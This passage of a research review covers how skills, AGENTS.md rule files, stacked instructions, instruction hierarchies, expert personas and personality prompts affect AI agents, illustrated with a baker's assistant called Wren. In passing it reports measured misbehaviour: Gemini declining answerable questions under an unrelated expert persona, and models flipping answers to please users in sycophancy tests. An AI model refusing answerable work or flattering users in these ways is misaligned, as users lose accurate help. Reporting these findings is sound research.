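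One of the 46 cases was a spreadsheet task that asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. Suppose a country exports goods worth 300, imports goods worth 250 and has a GDP of 1,000. The task requires

(300 − 250) / 1,000 × 100 = 5

With the skill loaded, the agent left out the multiplication:

(300 − 250) / 1,000 = 0.05

The test failed because every value was about 100 times too small. In the comparison run, the agent multiplied by 100 and passed.

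The agent had loaded a skill on the right subject and had the right definition of net exports. It made its mistake at the last step, when it had to apply general guidance to this request. Storing 0.05 and displaying it as 5% in a spreadsheet is a common and good practice, and a skill could easily encourage it. But it is wrong when whatever reads the file, here a test program, requires the number 5. A line in the skill telling the agent to check which form the task requires would probably have prevented the error.

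Dong and colleagues emphasise that only two of the 125 failures came from a skill that didn't suit the task, but this is partly because they offered only skills whose descriptions closely matched the curated one. Only 38 of the failures were compared with a run that had no skill. In the other 87, a different skill did better, so the failing skill may have been no worse than having no skill. Each comparison also rests on single runs, and an agent that passes half the time will often fail once and pass once by chance. These limits make the study better evidence of how skills cause errors than of how often they do.

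Skills can also waste effort when the task succeeds. Dong and colleagues found 182 pairs of runs in which both passed but one skill increased both time and token use, more than doubling at least one of them. Extra procedure caused the increase in 114 pairs, most often through repeated testing after the work was done. The length of the skill's own text caused it in 43. An agent may work through every item on a checklist suited to a major change to a program, even when the change is too small to need it.

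Skills can lower or raise the cost of a run. In SkillsBench, they cut Opus 4.7's average cost per run from $10.99 to $6.37 in OpenHands, presumably because the agent spent less time looking for a method. In Claude Code, they raised it from $5.21 to $6.74.

### Missing procedures and existing ones

How much a skill helps or harms depends on what the model would have done without it. The flood skill replaced guesswork with an established method, and the pass rate rose by 67 points. On the exam-scheduling task, agents already had a workable method, and the skill seems to have interfered with it. This would also explain why gains are small in the fields that models know best.

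| Field in SkillsBench | Tasks | Without skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 28.8 |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3% | 24.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 18.9 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 15.7 |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 14.2 |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 12.6 |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 11.6 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 9.7 |

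Li and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contains few specialised procedures but plenty of code and mathematics. They didn't test this, but the small gain in software engineering agrees with Yang and Fan's finding that public skills did not help with web development.

A low score without skills doesn't reliably predict that a skill will help. Without skills, agents did worst in finance and fairly well in natural science, yet skills added only 14.2 points in finance and twice as much in natural science. A skill can supply the procedure when a task is hard because the model doesn't know it, but may add very little when the procedure itself is hard to carry out. Weaker models don't always gain more, either. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite started lowest of the 18 models and gained least, perhaps because it seldom opened the skills and couldn't always follow them when it did.

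Askell's advice to start from the model's failures therefore suits skills too. For the baker's almond tart, the model would probably list the ingredients by weight and mark the allergens without instructions. It has no information about her kitchen handling nuts or the sentence she wants at the end of the label, so the line that supplies these is likely to be the most useful of the four.

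## Standing rules: what is obeyed when rules are many or in conflict

The rules in a file such as AGENTS.md apply to every task in a project, and coding agents generally follow them. But in two controlled studies, having such a file made no clear difference to how many programming tasks the agents solved.

### Followed, but no more successful

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on two sets of tasks from real software projects. SWE-bench Lite is an established benchmark of 300 tasks from popular projects that have no rule files. The researchers built the other set, CTXBench, from 138 tasks in 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written a rule file. Each agent tried every task once with no file and once with a file that a model had written using the agent's own setup command. On CTXBench, it also tried each task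 with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed every test. These are the CTXBench results, with the average cost per task in dollars.

| Agent | Solved, no file | Solved, model-written file | Solved, developers' file | Cost, no file | Cost, model-written file | Cost, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
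| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3 30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On average, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 points and the model-written files lowered it by about 2, but neither change is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.37). Most of the gain from the developers' files comes from Qwen, and the other three agents gained half a point on average. Success was about four points higher with the developers' files than with the model-written ones, which is barely significant (p = 0.038).

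The effect on cost is much clearer. Model-written files raised the cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. The agents did more because they followed the files' instructions, running more tests, searching and reading more files, and using the tools named in the files. For example, they ran uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that gap must come from the projects, since a file usually mentions uv because the project uses it. Removing the section on testing from the model-written files cut GPT-5.2's cost on CTXBench from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, with little change in success.

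Many rule files also describe how the project's folders fit together. These overviews did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 Mini took longer, partly because it searched for and read the rule file, sometimes repeatedly, even though the text was already in its context.

Developers want more from a rule file than passing tests. A team may require uv, or a certain way of naming functions, for reasons that no test checks. An agent that complies does something the team asked for, even if it solves the same number of tasks.

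Khatri got a similar result with newer models. His 288 scored runs compared no file, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, and a folder of project notes that the agent could open at any time. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of runs with no file and 55.6% in each of the other two conditions. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% with no file, 56.9% with AGENTS.md and 52.9% with the notes. Since his equivalence test could rule out only effects of 10 to 15 points or more, a real gain of five points would fit his data as well as Gloaguen and colleagues'. The two studies also overlap, because both drew tasks from opshin, a compiler project.

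To find out why the file didn't help, Khatri read the attempts that had failed only a few tests. In one, the agent built the required optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, it retried after a login token expired, although the task required renewing the token before then. These were faults of design and execution, so a better-informed agent would have made the same mistakes. Khatri then reran two of these tasks with both agents, and the file never turned a failure into a pass.

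One line did seem to change how an agent worked. The AGENTS.md for opshin includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt, down from 3.67 without it, and the average attempt took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. This is tentative, because it rests on five tasks, Codex showed no such saving, and Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards. Khatri cites earlier work by Lulla and colleagues in which agents finished faster with AGENTS.md, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. The opshin result suggests a reason for the disagreement, since files that steer agents away from slow steps should save time, while those that require extra checks should add it.

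### Why task-specific skills help more

Curated skills raised success by 16.6 points on average in SkillsBench, far more than any rule file did in these two studies. The obvious difference is that a skill covers a known kind of task. The flood skill, for example, named the statistical distribution that the task needed. An AGENTS.md has to cover every future task in the project, so most of it is irrelevant to any particular bug. Khatri leaves open whether context written for a specific task would help, and a good skill is that kind of context.

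Rule files also tend to repeat what the agent can find elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the documentation from the CTXBench projects, model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the files developers had written. So even a generated AGENTS.md may be worth having in a project with no README.

The choice of tasks widens the gap. SkillsBench left out tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, while neither rule-file study chose tasks because the file would help. The rule-file studies also covered only Python programming, and software engineering was one of the fields where skills helped least. The file's name probably matters very little. The flood procedure would presumably help just as much with floods if it were pasted into AGENTS.md, but it would also take up space in every other session.

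### Twenty rules at 95%

In *Audit your Agent files*, the developer Addy Osmani (2026) describes how people add a rule each time the agent makes a mistake, until the file grows so long that the agent follows it less well. He admits that his own files have passed Anthropic's recommended 200 lines.

Even if the model follows each rule as reliably as before, a longer list leaves more chances to break one. If a file has 20 rules and the model follows each in 95% of answers, independently of the others, it will follow all 20 in about 36% of answers.

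```
average number of rules kept         20 × 0.95     = 19

answers that keep all 20             0.95^20       = 0.36

reliability each rule would need
for 90% of answers to keep all 20    0.90^(1/20)   = 0.995
```

The average answer keeps 19 of the 20 rules, which sounds excellent, yet almost two answers in three break at least one.

The 36% figure assumes that the failures are independent. If the model broke all its rules in the same 5% of answers, the other 95% would follow every rule. If it never broke two rules in the same answer, no answer would follow them all, because each would break exactly one.

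*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested this assumption by giving 15 models between one and twelve rules at a time and checking the answers with programs. There were 36 kinds of rules, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. Answers that broke one rule were only slightly more likely to break another, with an average correlation of 0.067, so multiplying the rates is a reasonable approximation.

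However, it works only for one model at a time. With eight rules, the 15 models together kept 40.7% of individual rules and kept all eight in 5.7% of answers, whereas multiplying the average rate gives 0.407^8, or less than 0.1%. The average combines strong models with very weak ones, and the strong ones supply most of the perfect answers. Some models also fail many rules in the same answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 42.1% of individual rules and all the rules in 39.4% of answers, so it seldom kept only some of them. More than half of its answers lacked the tags that should have marked the text for scoring, which may have caused many checks to fail at once.

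Vasileva's rules are harder than most lines in an AGENTS.md. With up to six rules, GPT-5.5, the best model, followed all of them in at least half of its answers. Claude Opus 4.7 did so with up to five. Twelve of the 15 models were below half with three rules. Asking a model to plan first made no difference. Letting it correct its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the number of rules it could follow by only one or two.

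### The compliance curve

Eliav (2026) tested many more rules, and easier ones, in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules were always the same. They set the word-count range, number of paragraphs, first word and closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of essays that kept every rule. Each figure is based on 160 essays.

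| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Given 120 or 160 rules, no model wrote an essay that followed all of them, whether the rules were presented as a Markdown list, plain text, prose or a table.

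Sonnet 5's share of perfect essays fell from 93.8% with ten rules to 23.8% with 40, a steeper fall than the extra chances to fail can explain on their own. If its failures were independent and the rules equally hard, the ten-rule result would mean that it kept each rule 99.4% of the time, and 77% of essays with 40 rules would be perfect. The actual figure implies that it kept each rule 96.5% of the time. So each added rule seems to make the model slightly less likely to follow the others, as well as giving it one more to break. The average rule was probably also easier in the longer lists, since the five fixed rules made up a smaller part of them.

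Many developers have heard that models can follow only 150 to 200 instructions. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*, that figure goes back to IFScale, a benchmark that Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* The benchmark gives a model a list of up to 500 words to include in a business report and counts how many of them appear.

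| Model | 10 words | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 98.0% | 94.4% | 77.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |

Accuracy fell in three ways as the list of words grew. The best reasoning models stayed almost perfect up to a threshold and then dropped, others declined steadily, and the weakest lost most of their accuracy by the time the list reached a hundred words. With around 150 to 200 words, models were more likely to miss words late in the list. With 300 or more, they missed words throughout, so putting the important ones first helped less.

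These results are out of date for the strongest models. When Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for agents, repeated the test in 2026, the new models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of the words as the list grew to 5,000, apart from one dip, while Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. Arize concludes that skill files no longer need to be short for models to follow them.

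That conclusion goes further than the test supports, as Arize partly concedes. Including a word is an unusually easy rule to follow because the word can go anywhere and needs no further attention once written, whereas a ban or a length limit applies until the last sentence. Eliav's models were also recent, yet none could write an essay that kept 120 mixed rules. The two tests also measure success differently. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 words scores almost perfectly on IFScale even though about 50 words are missing.

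The number of rules a model can follow depends on the task. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) had GPT-4o mini replace certain words with others in a meaningless text, and it could apply 37 or 38 such rules with 95% accuracy. On IFScale, the same model included only 65.6% of 50 required words. Real instructions can be harder than either. Kutomanov cites AgentIF, a benchmark built from system prompts and requests in real agent applications, where even the best model tested followed fewer than 30% of them completely.

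### Rules that get in each other's way

Models break some rules because of the other rules they are given. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 wrote Python code under style rules, including a limit on characters per line. Gemini kept to the limit 99% of the time when it was the only rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude fell from 97% to 2%. These figures count only the line limit, so having more rules to break doesn't explain the drop. Following another rule may have made the lines too long, as a rule asking for descriptive names could.

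*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) measured how often models followed each instruction when answering requests for advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 96.4% with one instruction to 82.7% with five and 60.4% with 20. GPT-5 mini fell to about 20%. In tests of 231 pairs of instructions with Sonnet, some pairs conflicted, most often when one instruction required the answer in JSON, a format of labelled data fields. An instruction in SOUL.md to use dry humour could easily clash in the same way with a program's requirement for JSON.

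Vasileva found hardly any interference of this kind, but her software had already removed combinations of rules that no answer could satisfy. It rejected about 98% of the twelve-rule combinations it drew. Someone writing a rule file has no such filter and may add a rule that contradicts an earlier one.

Models handle contradictory instructions differently. In its own published comparison, the company Deccan AI reports that GPT-5.2 scored about 70% whether or not the instructions in a prompt conflicted. When they did, it tended to point out the contradiction and suggest a way forward. Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.6% when instructions were merely in tension and 44.8% when they contradicted each other. It more often tried to satisfy both without mentioning the problem, and satisfied neither. An author who tests only compatible instructions would not see this difference.

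### Which instruction takes priority

If the conflicting instructions come from different people, the model's training should help it choose. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to rank the system prompt above the user's message, and the user's message above text returned by a tool. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

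OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the document that sets out how its models should behave, had five levels of authority in its late-2025 versions:

| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, including through system messages | OpenAI, but not developers or users |
| Developer | The person or company that builds the application | OpenAI's higher-level rules |
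| User | The person in the conversation | Any higher level |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default | Developers and users, even by implication |

Quoted text, attached files and tool results have no authority of their own, although a higher-level instruction can tell the model to follow them.

In this scheme, an instruction file's authority depends on how the harness delivers it. When OpenClaw runs on Codex, SOUL.md arrives as developer instructions and should outrank the user's messages. A skill that the model opens with a file-reading tool arrives as a tool result, which has the lowest rank, and gets its authority from the line in the system prompt that told the model to open it. Claude Code sends CLAUDE.md as a user message, so if a line in that file conflicts with what the user types next, both have the same rank and the scheme doesn't determine which one the model should follow.

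Training does not guarantee that a model will respect the ranking. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave six models a formatting rule in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message, such as writing entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case. Even the best model followed the system prompt less than half the time. The models often favoured one of the two formats regardless of which message asked for it. They also gave a rule more weight when its wording attributed it to an authority or an expert than when it was simply placed in the system prompt. Those models are now old, and vendors have since trained theirs further on such conflicts, so current models may do considerably better.

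Placement can matter even without a conflict, but not in a consistent direction. Eliav put the same 160 rules either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Moving them to the user's message raised the share of rules kept by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B. For Claude Sonnet 5 there was no clear difference. So a higher rank in a conflict does not mean that a model will remember more of a long list. (In some models, rules also fade as a conversation goes on, prohibitions faster than requirements, according to *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026).)

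The baker's SOUL.md includes the line "Keep customers' details out of group chats". Suppose someone in a group chat asks Wren for another customer's phone number. OpenClaw places the line in the system prompt, so a model that respects the ranking should refuse. But even if it refused 99% of the time, a hundred such requests would produce about one leak. If the baker can't accept that, she should store the phone numbers where the agent can't access them.

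## Knowledge and accuracy: why an expert persona does not make an expert

Suppose the baker adds "You are a world-class pastry chef" to Wren's file and asks how long croissant dough can rest in her fridge. The new line contains nothing about dough, so any facts in the answer must come from the model's weights or from other text in the context. At most, the line could lead the model to include facts it learned in training but would otherwise have left out, and expert personas have rarely done this on difficult exam questions. By contrast, "Our fridge runs at 7°C" adds knowledge, because no model could have learned that in training.

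Ji and colleagues give an example in which a persona seems to have helped. They asked for Python code to detect, predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries, and the model produced a generic prediction program. When they added "as a data scientist", the answer also included a warning that giving a lot of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The added words contain no medical information, so the model must already have had this knowledge. But this is one pair of answers, chosen as an illustration, and another run of the plain request might have included the warning too.

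Adding facts helps only if the model uses them. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from a supplied text and apply it. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7% of 1,899 tasks. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports that models often fall back on their training when the supplied text contradicts it. A fridge temperature doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training, so it should be one of the easier facts for Wren to use.

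### The Wharton study

The advice to give a model an expert role spread soon after ChatGPT's release, but early studies of it had conflicting results. In 2024, Kong and colleagues reported that role-play improved reasoning, while Zheng and colleagues found no reliable benefit across 162 roles. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, reviewed 21 papers from this period. Fifteen tested only OpenAI's models, and some did not test the models without a persona for comparison.

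In December 2025, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton business school published *Playing Pretend*, a larger test with proper controls. They gave six models 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which people with a PhD in the subject score about 65%. They also used 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question. They compared a baseline with eight expert personas, such as "a world-class expert in Physics", and three personas with little knowledge: a layperson, a young child, and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

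On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona significantly raised any model's accuracy. The only significant gain came from a young-child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points (interval 2.9 to 16.4). On MMLU-Pro, expert personas did not significantly improve five of the six models, and nine comparisons showed significant losses. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved with all five expert personas reported for it, including a gain of 8.9 points (3.3 to 14.8) with the engineering expert. Basil and colleagues call both exceptions quirks of particular models. With this many comparisons, a few should look significant by chance, but five gains in one model are harder to dismiss, even if they are not independent because they share a baseline.

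Matching the expert persona to the question didn't help either. On GPQA Diamond, models given a physics-expert persona did no better on physics questions than the baseline. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given a persona with an unrelated specialism, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts per question, usually saying it lacked the expertise, even though the persona hadn't changed the knowledge in its weights.

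The personas with little knowledge lowered accuracy more often. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that the toddler persona lowered accuracy in four of the six models.

The expert personas may have looked slightly less useful because the study's system prompt already called the model "a very intelligent assistant". The study therefore seems to have measured what a claim of expertise adds to a claim of intelligence.

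Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a little more benefit from narrow specialists. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks, and expert personas either helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Each step from a broad expert to a more specialised one added about 0.8 points. But another model had written the specialist personas after reading each question. A persona such as "expert in the properties of the ceiling function" identifies the mathematics needed for the answer, so some of this small gain may come from the added information.

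### PRISM: lower test scores and more refusals

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), a study from the University of Southern California, reported a clearer loss of accuracy. It tested six open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion weights, with each persona written at three lengths, from a label such as "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 150 tokens. On MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest.

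The personas had the opposite effect on safety tests. A long description of a "safety monitor" raised the share of JailbreakBench attacks that the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%, a gain of 17.7 points. The shortest version gained 8.9 points. JailbreakBench had only 79 prompts in this study, so 17.7 points means 14 more refusals, and the paper's main results put the rise at 55.7% to 69.6%, or 11 more. The safety tests used only harmful or suspect requests, so they can't show whether the persona also made the model refuse harmless ones. (Whether more refusals mean different values is a separate question.)

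Hu and colleagues also report that personas have stronger effects, good and bad, on models trained more heavily to follow system prompts. The table lists three models, from the least of this training to the most. Refusal rates are averages over three safety tests.

| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, matching persona | Refusals, no persona | Refusals, matching persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 85.5% | 87.4% |
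| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 60.3% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 52.9% | 62.0% |

The pattern exists but is weaker than it looks, because Mistral already refused most of the harmful requests and had little room to improve. As a share of the requests not already refused, the gains in refusals are 13%, 18% and 19%, which are not far apart.

Llama's 22-point loss on MMLU is also suspicious. In social sciences, its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, but a model that had trouble recalling facts should fall no lower than about 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The persona for those questions just described a capable and helpful assistant, and the same persona lowered Llama's accuracy by only about six points on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects.

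The scoring method may be responsible. The researchers counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D a model rated most probable as the next token as its choice, rather than having it write an answer. A persona that makes the model more likely to begin with a sentence could change those probabilities without changing the answer it would eventually give. Llama also lost 4.4 points when the researchers emptied its system prompt, so its score seems sensitive to changes that have nothing to do with expertise.

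Hu and colleagues propose PRISM as a remedy. They train a small set of extra weights on the model's own best persona answers, along with a switch that turns those weights on or off for each request. On Qwen, the switch turned them on for about 6% of MMLU questions and at least 73% of safety prompts, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%.

### Recall against instruction-following

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode at the expense of recalling facts, though they did not look for such a mode in the activations. The explanation fits several of their results. Longer personas lowered MMLU scores more and increased refusals more, and a persona also caused errors in some simple reasoning. When asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, Mistral correctly answered 35/36 without a persona. With a mathematician persona,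 it counted nine outcomes below 3 when there is only one.

Ji and colleagues, however, found that personas made all eight of their models worse at keeping to explicit constraints. If personas strengthened instruction-following in general, the models should have improved. Adjusting for length barely changed the effect, so longer answers don't explain it. The decline was largest for constraints on an answer's content and smaller for constraints on its outer structure. Perhaps the model follows the persona at the expense of its other instructions. If so, the persona is one more competing rule, and Hu and colleagues' idea of a single "mode" is too simple.

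A persona may also change accuracy by making a model favour certain answers, which helps in some cases and hurts in others. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked five medical models whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. Telling the models that they were emergency doctors or nurses raised accuracy by about 20 points on emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on primary-care cases. If the personas made the models more likely to recommend the emergency department, that would produce both results without any change in the models' medical knowledge.

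### Why it is easier to lower performance than to raise it

A model can't reliably state facts it never learned, though it can omit or misstate those it did. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly by default and has learned enough to answer 80. Apart from lucky guesses, a persona can add at most five correct answers, but a bad one can remove as many as 75.

Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, tested personas on 100 school mathematics problems, describing the model either as a strong student or as a weak one who makes realistic mistakes.

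| Model | No persona | Weak student | Strong student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 78.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 78.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 97.0% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

Several models had almost no room to improve. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo had room but gained only three and two points, respectively. The largest gain in any version of the experiment was 5.6 points, for Llama with a worked example. Claude fell to 27.0% when the researchers asked it to revise its answers to better suit the weak student.

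Senthil Kumar and colleagues found that a single sentence about above- or below-average ability made no difference to the output. The longer description of the weak student explicitly asked for mistakes, so the drop in performance was partly due to models following that instruction. Even then, o1 got the same answers right for both students, though it wrote its reasoning in a clearly different style for each.

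Newer models also read too well when told to play a weaker reader. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, had models take Norwegian reading tests as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 who "may not always answer correctly". Real pupils averaged 68.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5%. Limiting how many statements from the text the model could work with made the results more realistic than describing a child did.

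Persona details unrelated to ability can also lower accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models a name or a favourite colour, and performance fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. Their measure takes the worst of twelve names or six colours for each task, so it overstates the harm a typical name would do. Wren's name is probably harmless, but the baker can't be sure without testing it.

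### Open-ended work and newer models

Most questions people ask experts are open-ended. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, and an LLM judge scored the answers out of 5. With the best method of choosing a role, expert depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.01. Roles slightly improved responses to requests for advice and slightly worsened responses to requests for explanations.

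A more in-depth answer has more places to be wrong. Ji and colleagues examined 321 persona answers that contained specific claims unsupported by the conversation. The most common of these claims were statistics, followed by names of people or institutions. They did not check whether the claims were false. Personas reduced the score for avoiding such claims by at most 2.5 points, and the reduction disappeared when the researchers adjusted for answer length. Readers could still easily mistake the extra figures for expertise.

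The effect of expert personas on factual accuracy is largely untested in current frontier models. The Wharton models date from 2024 and 2025, and the only reasoning models among them, which work through a problem before answering, were small. Hu and colleagues' two reasoning models could not reason on MMLU because of how it was scored. Ji and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but their results on correctness depended on the judge.

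Specialists need to check the facts in open-ended expert work, and even they may find this hard. The three clinicians in Abdullahi and colleagues' study reported low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements of the quality of the models' reasoning.

These studies also tested short roles rather than a complete SOUL.md, and the models answered without looking anything up. An agent can search, and a persona file can affect whether it does. OpenClaw's template includes an instruction to look for an answer before asking the user, which could lead the agent to a file containing the facts it needs. If the baker keeps her recipes on the same computer, "Check the recipe folder first" will probably improve the agent's answers about croissants more than "You are a world-class pastry chef".

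## What the model says about itself and what it does

The instruction "Check the recipe folder first" specifies an action, while "You are agreeable" gives only a trait, from which the model has to infer what an agreeable assistant would do. A model given the second instruction will almost certainly describe itself as agreeable, but it may not act any differently. In *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), one-sentence personas of this kind clearly changed how 12 models answered personality questionnaires but had little consistent effect on their choices.

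### Personality tests for models

Most of this research uses the Big Five, which describes people by five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). A common test, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 statements about the respondent's personality. Researchers show a model one statement at a time and ask it to rate its agreement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

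*Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, by Serapio-García and colleagues and first released in 2023, reported that prompts reliably shift a model's scores on personality questionnaires in the intended direction. A model told that it is agreeable has to reject a statement about picking quarrels, and respond consistently to dozens of other statements that never use the word "agreeable". The finding therefore shows that a model can work out what a trait implies and describe itself accordingly.

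A questionnaire result does not show that the model will choose differently, because answering a questionnaire is still self-description, the weakest of the six tests. Serapio-García and colleagues also compared the scores with text that models wrote under the same persona descriptions. That is a stronger test, but writing in an agreeable voice is closer to style than to a decision.

### Two personas and two choices

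Han and colleagues tested the decisions of 12 models, ranging from Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. The 12 included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none was a reasoning model. Each model completed the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself in pursuit of a goal.

The researchers first compared how models without a persona described themselves with how they behaved, using five measures adapted from psychology: risk-taking, stereotyping, giving in to a user's opinion, and two kinds of honesty about confidence. About 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, well above the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, when chance would give 50%. The models' self-descriptions were therefore somewhat related to their behaviour,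 but nobody could have used human psychology to predict how. Only Qwen3 235B matched the human directions clearly more often than chance (82%).

For the persona test, they wrote one persona for agreeableness and one for self-regulation, each in three forms taken from earlier research. The first form began "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate", the second asked the model to respond in a way that matched such a description, and the third told it to adopt the identity and stay strictly within it. Each form had three sets of adjectives.

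The agreeable persona was paired with a test of sycophancy. The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user who prefers the opposite answer. The score is how often the model switches. The self-regulation persona was paired with the Columbia Card Task, in which a player decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Most cards earn points, but a bad one loses points and ends the game.

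The researchers then reversed the analysis, using logistic regression to predict from a model's scores whether it had been given the persona. A coefficient of zero means that the score does not help the prediction. The last column converts each coefficient into an odds ratio. A value of 37 means that a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the model had the persona by 37.

| Persona | Score used for the guess | Coefficient, across three forms | Change in odds |
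|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | × 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | × 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | × 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulated | Cards turned over | −0.14 to 0.20 | × 0.87 to 1.2 |

The questionnaire answers revealed both personas under every form, but play in the card game revealed neither, since none of its coefficients was significant. Sycophancy revealed the agreeable persona under at least one form (p < 0.001). Although this effect was small, it means the study does not show that personas never affect behaviour. The questionnaire and behavioural coefficients are not strictly comparable, because the questionnaire analysis used six trait scores at once and the behavioural analysis used one.

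### A disciplined Wren plays cards

Suppose the baker's nephew tries the self-regulation test on Wren, with numbers of his own for the card game.

```
Line added to SOUL.md
  You are disciplined, goal-oriented and focused.

Questionnaire item
  I keep to my goals even when something tempts me away from them.
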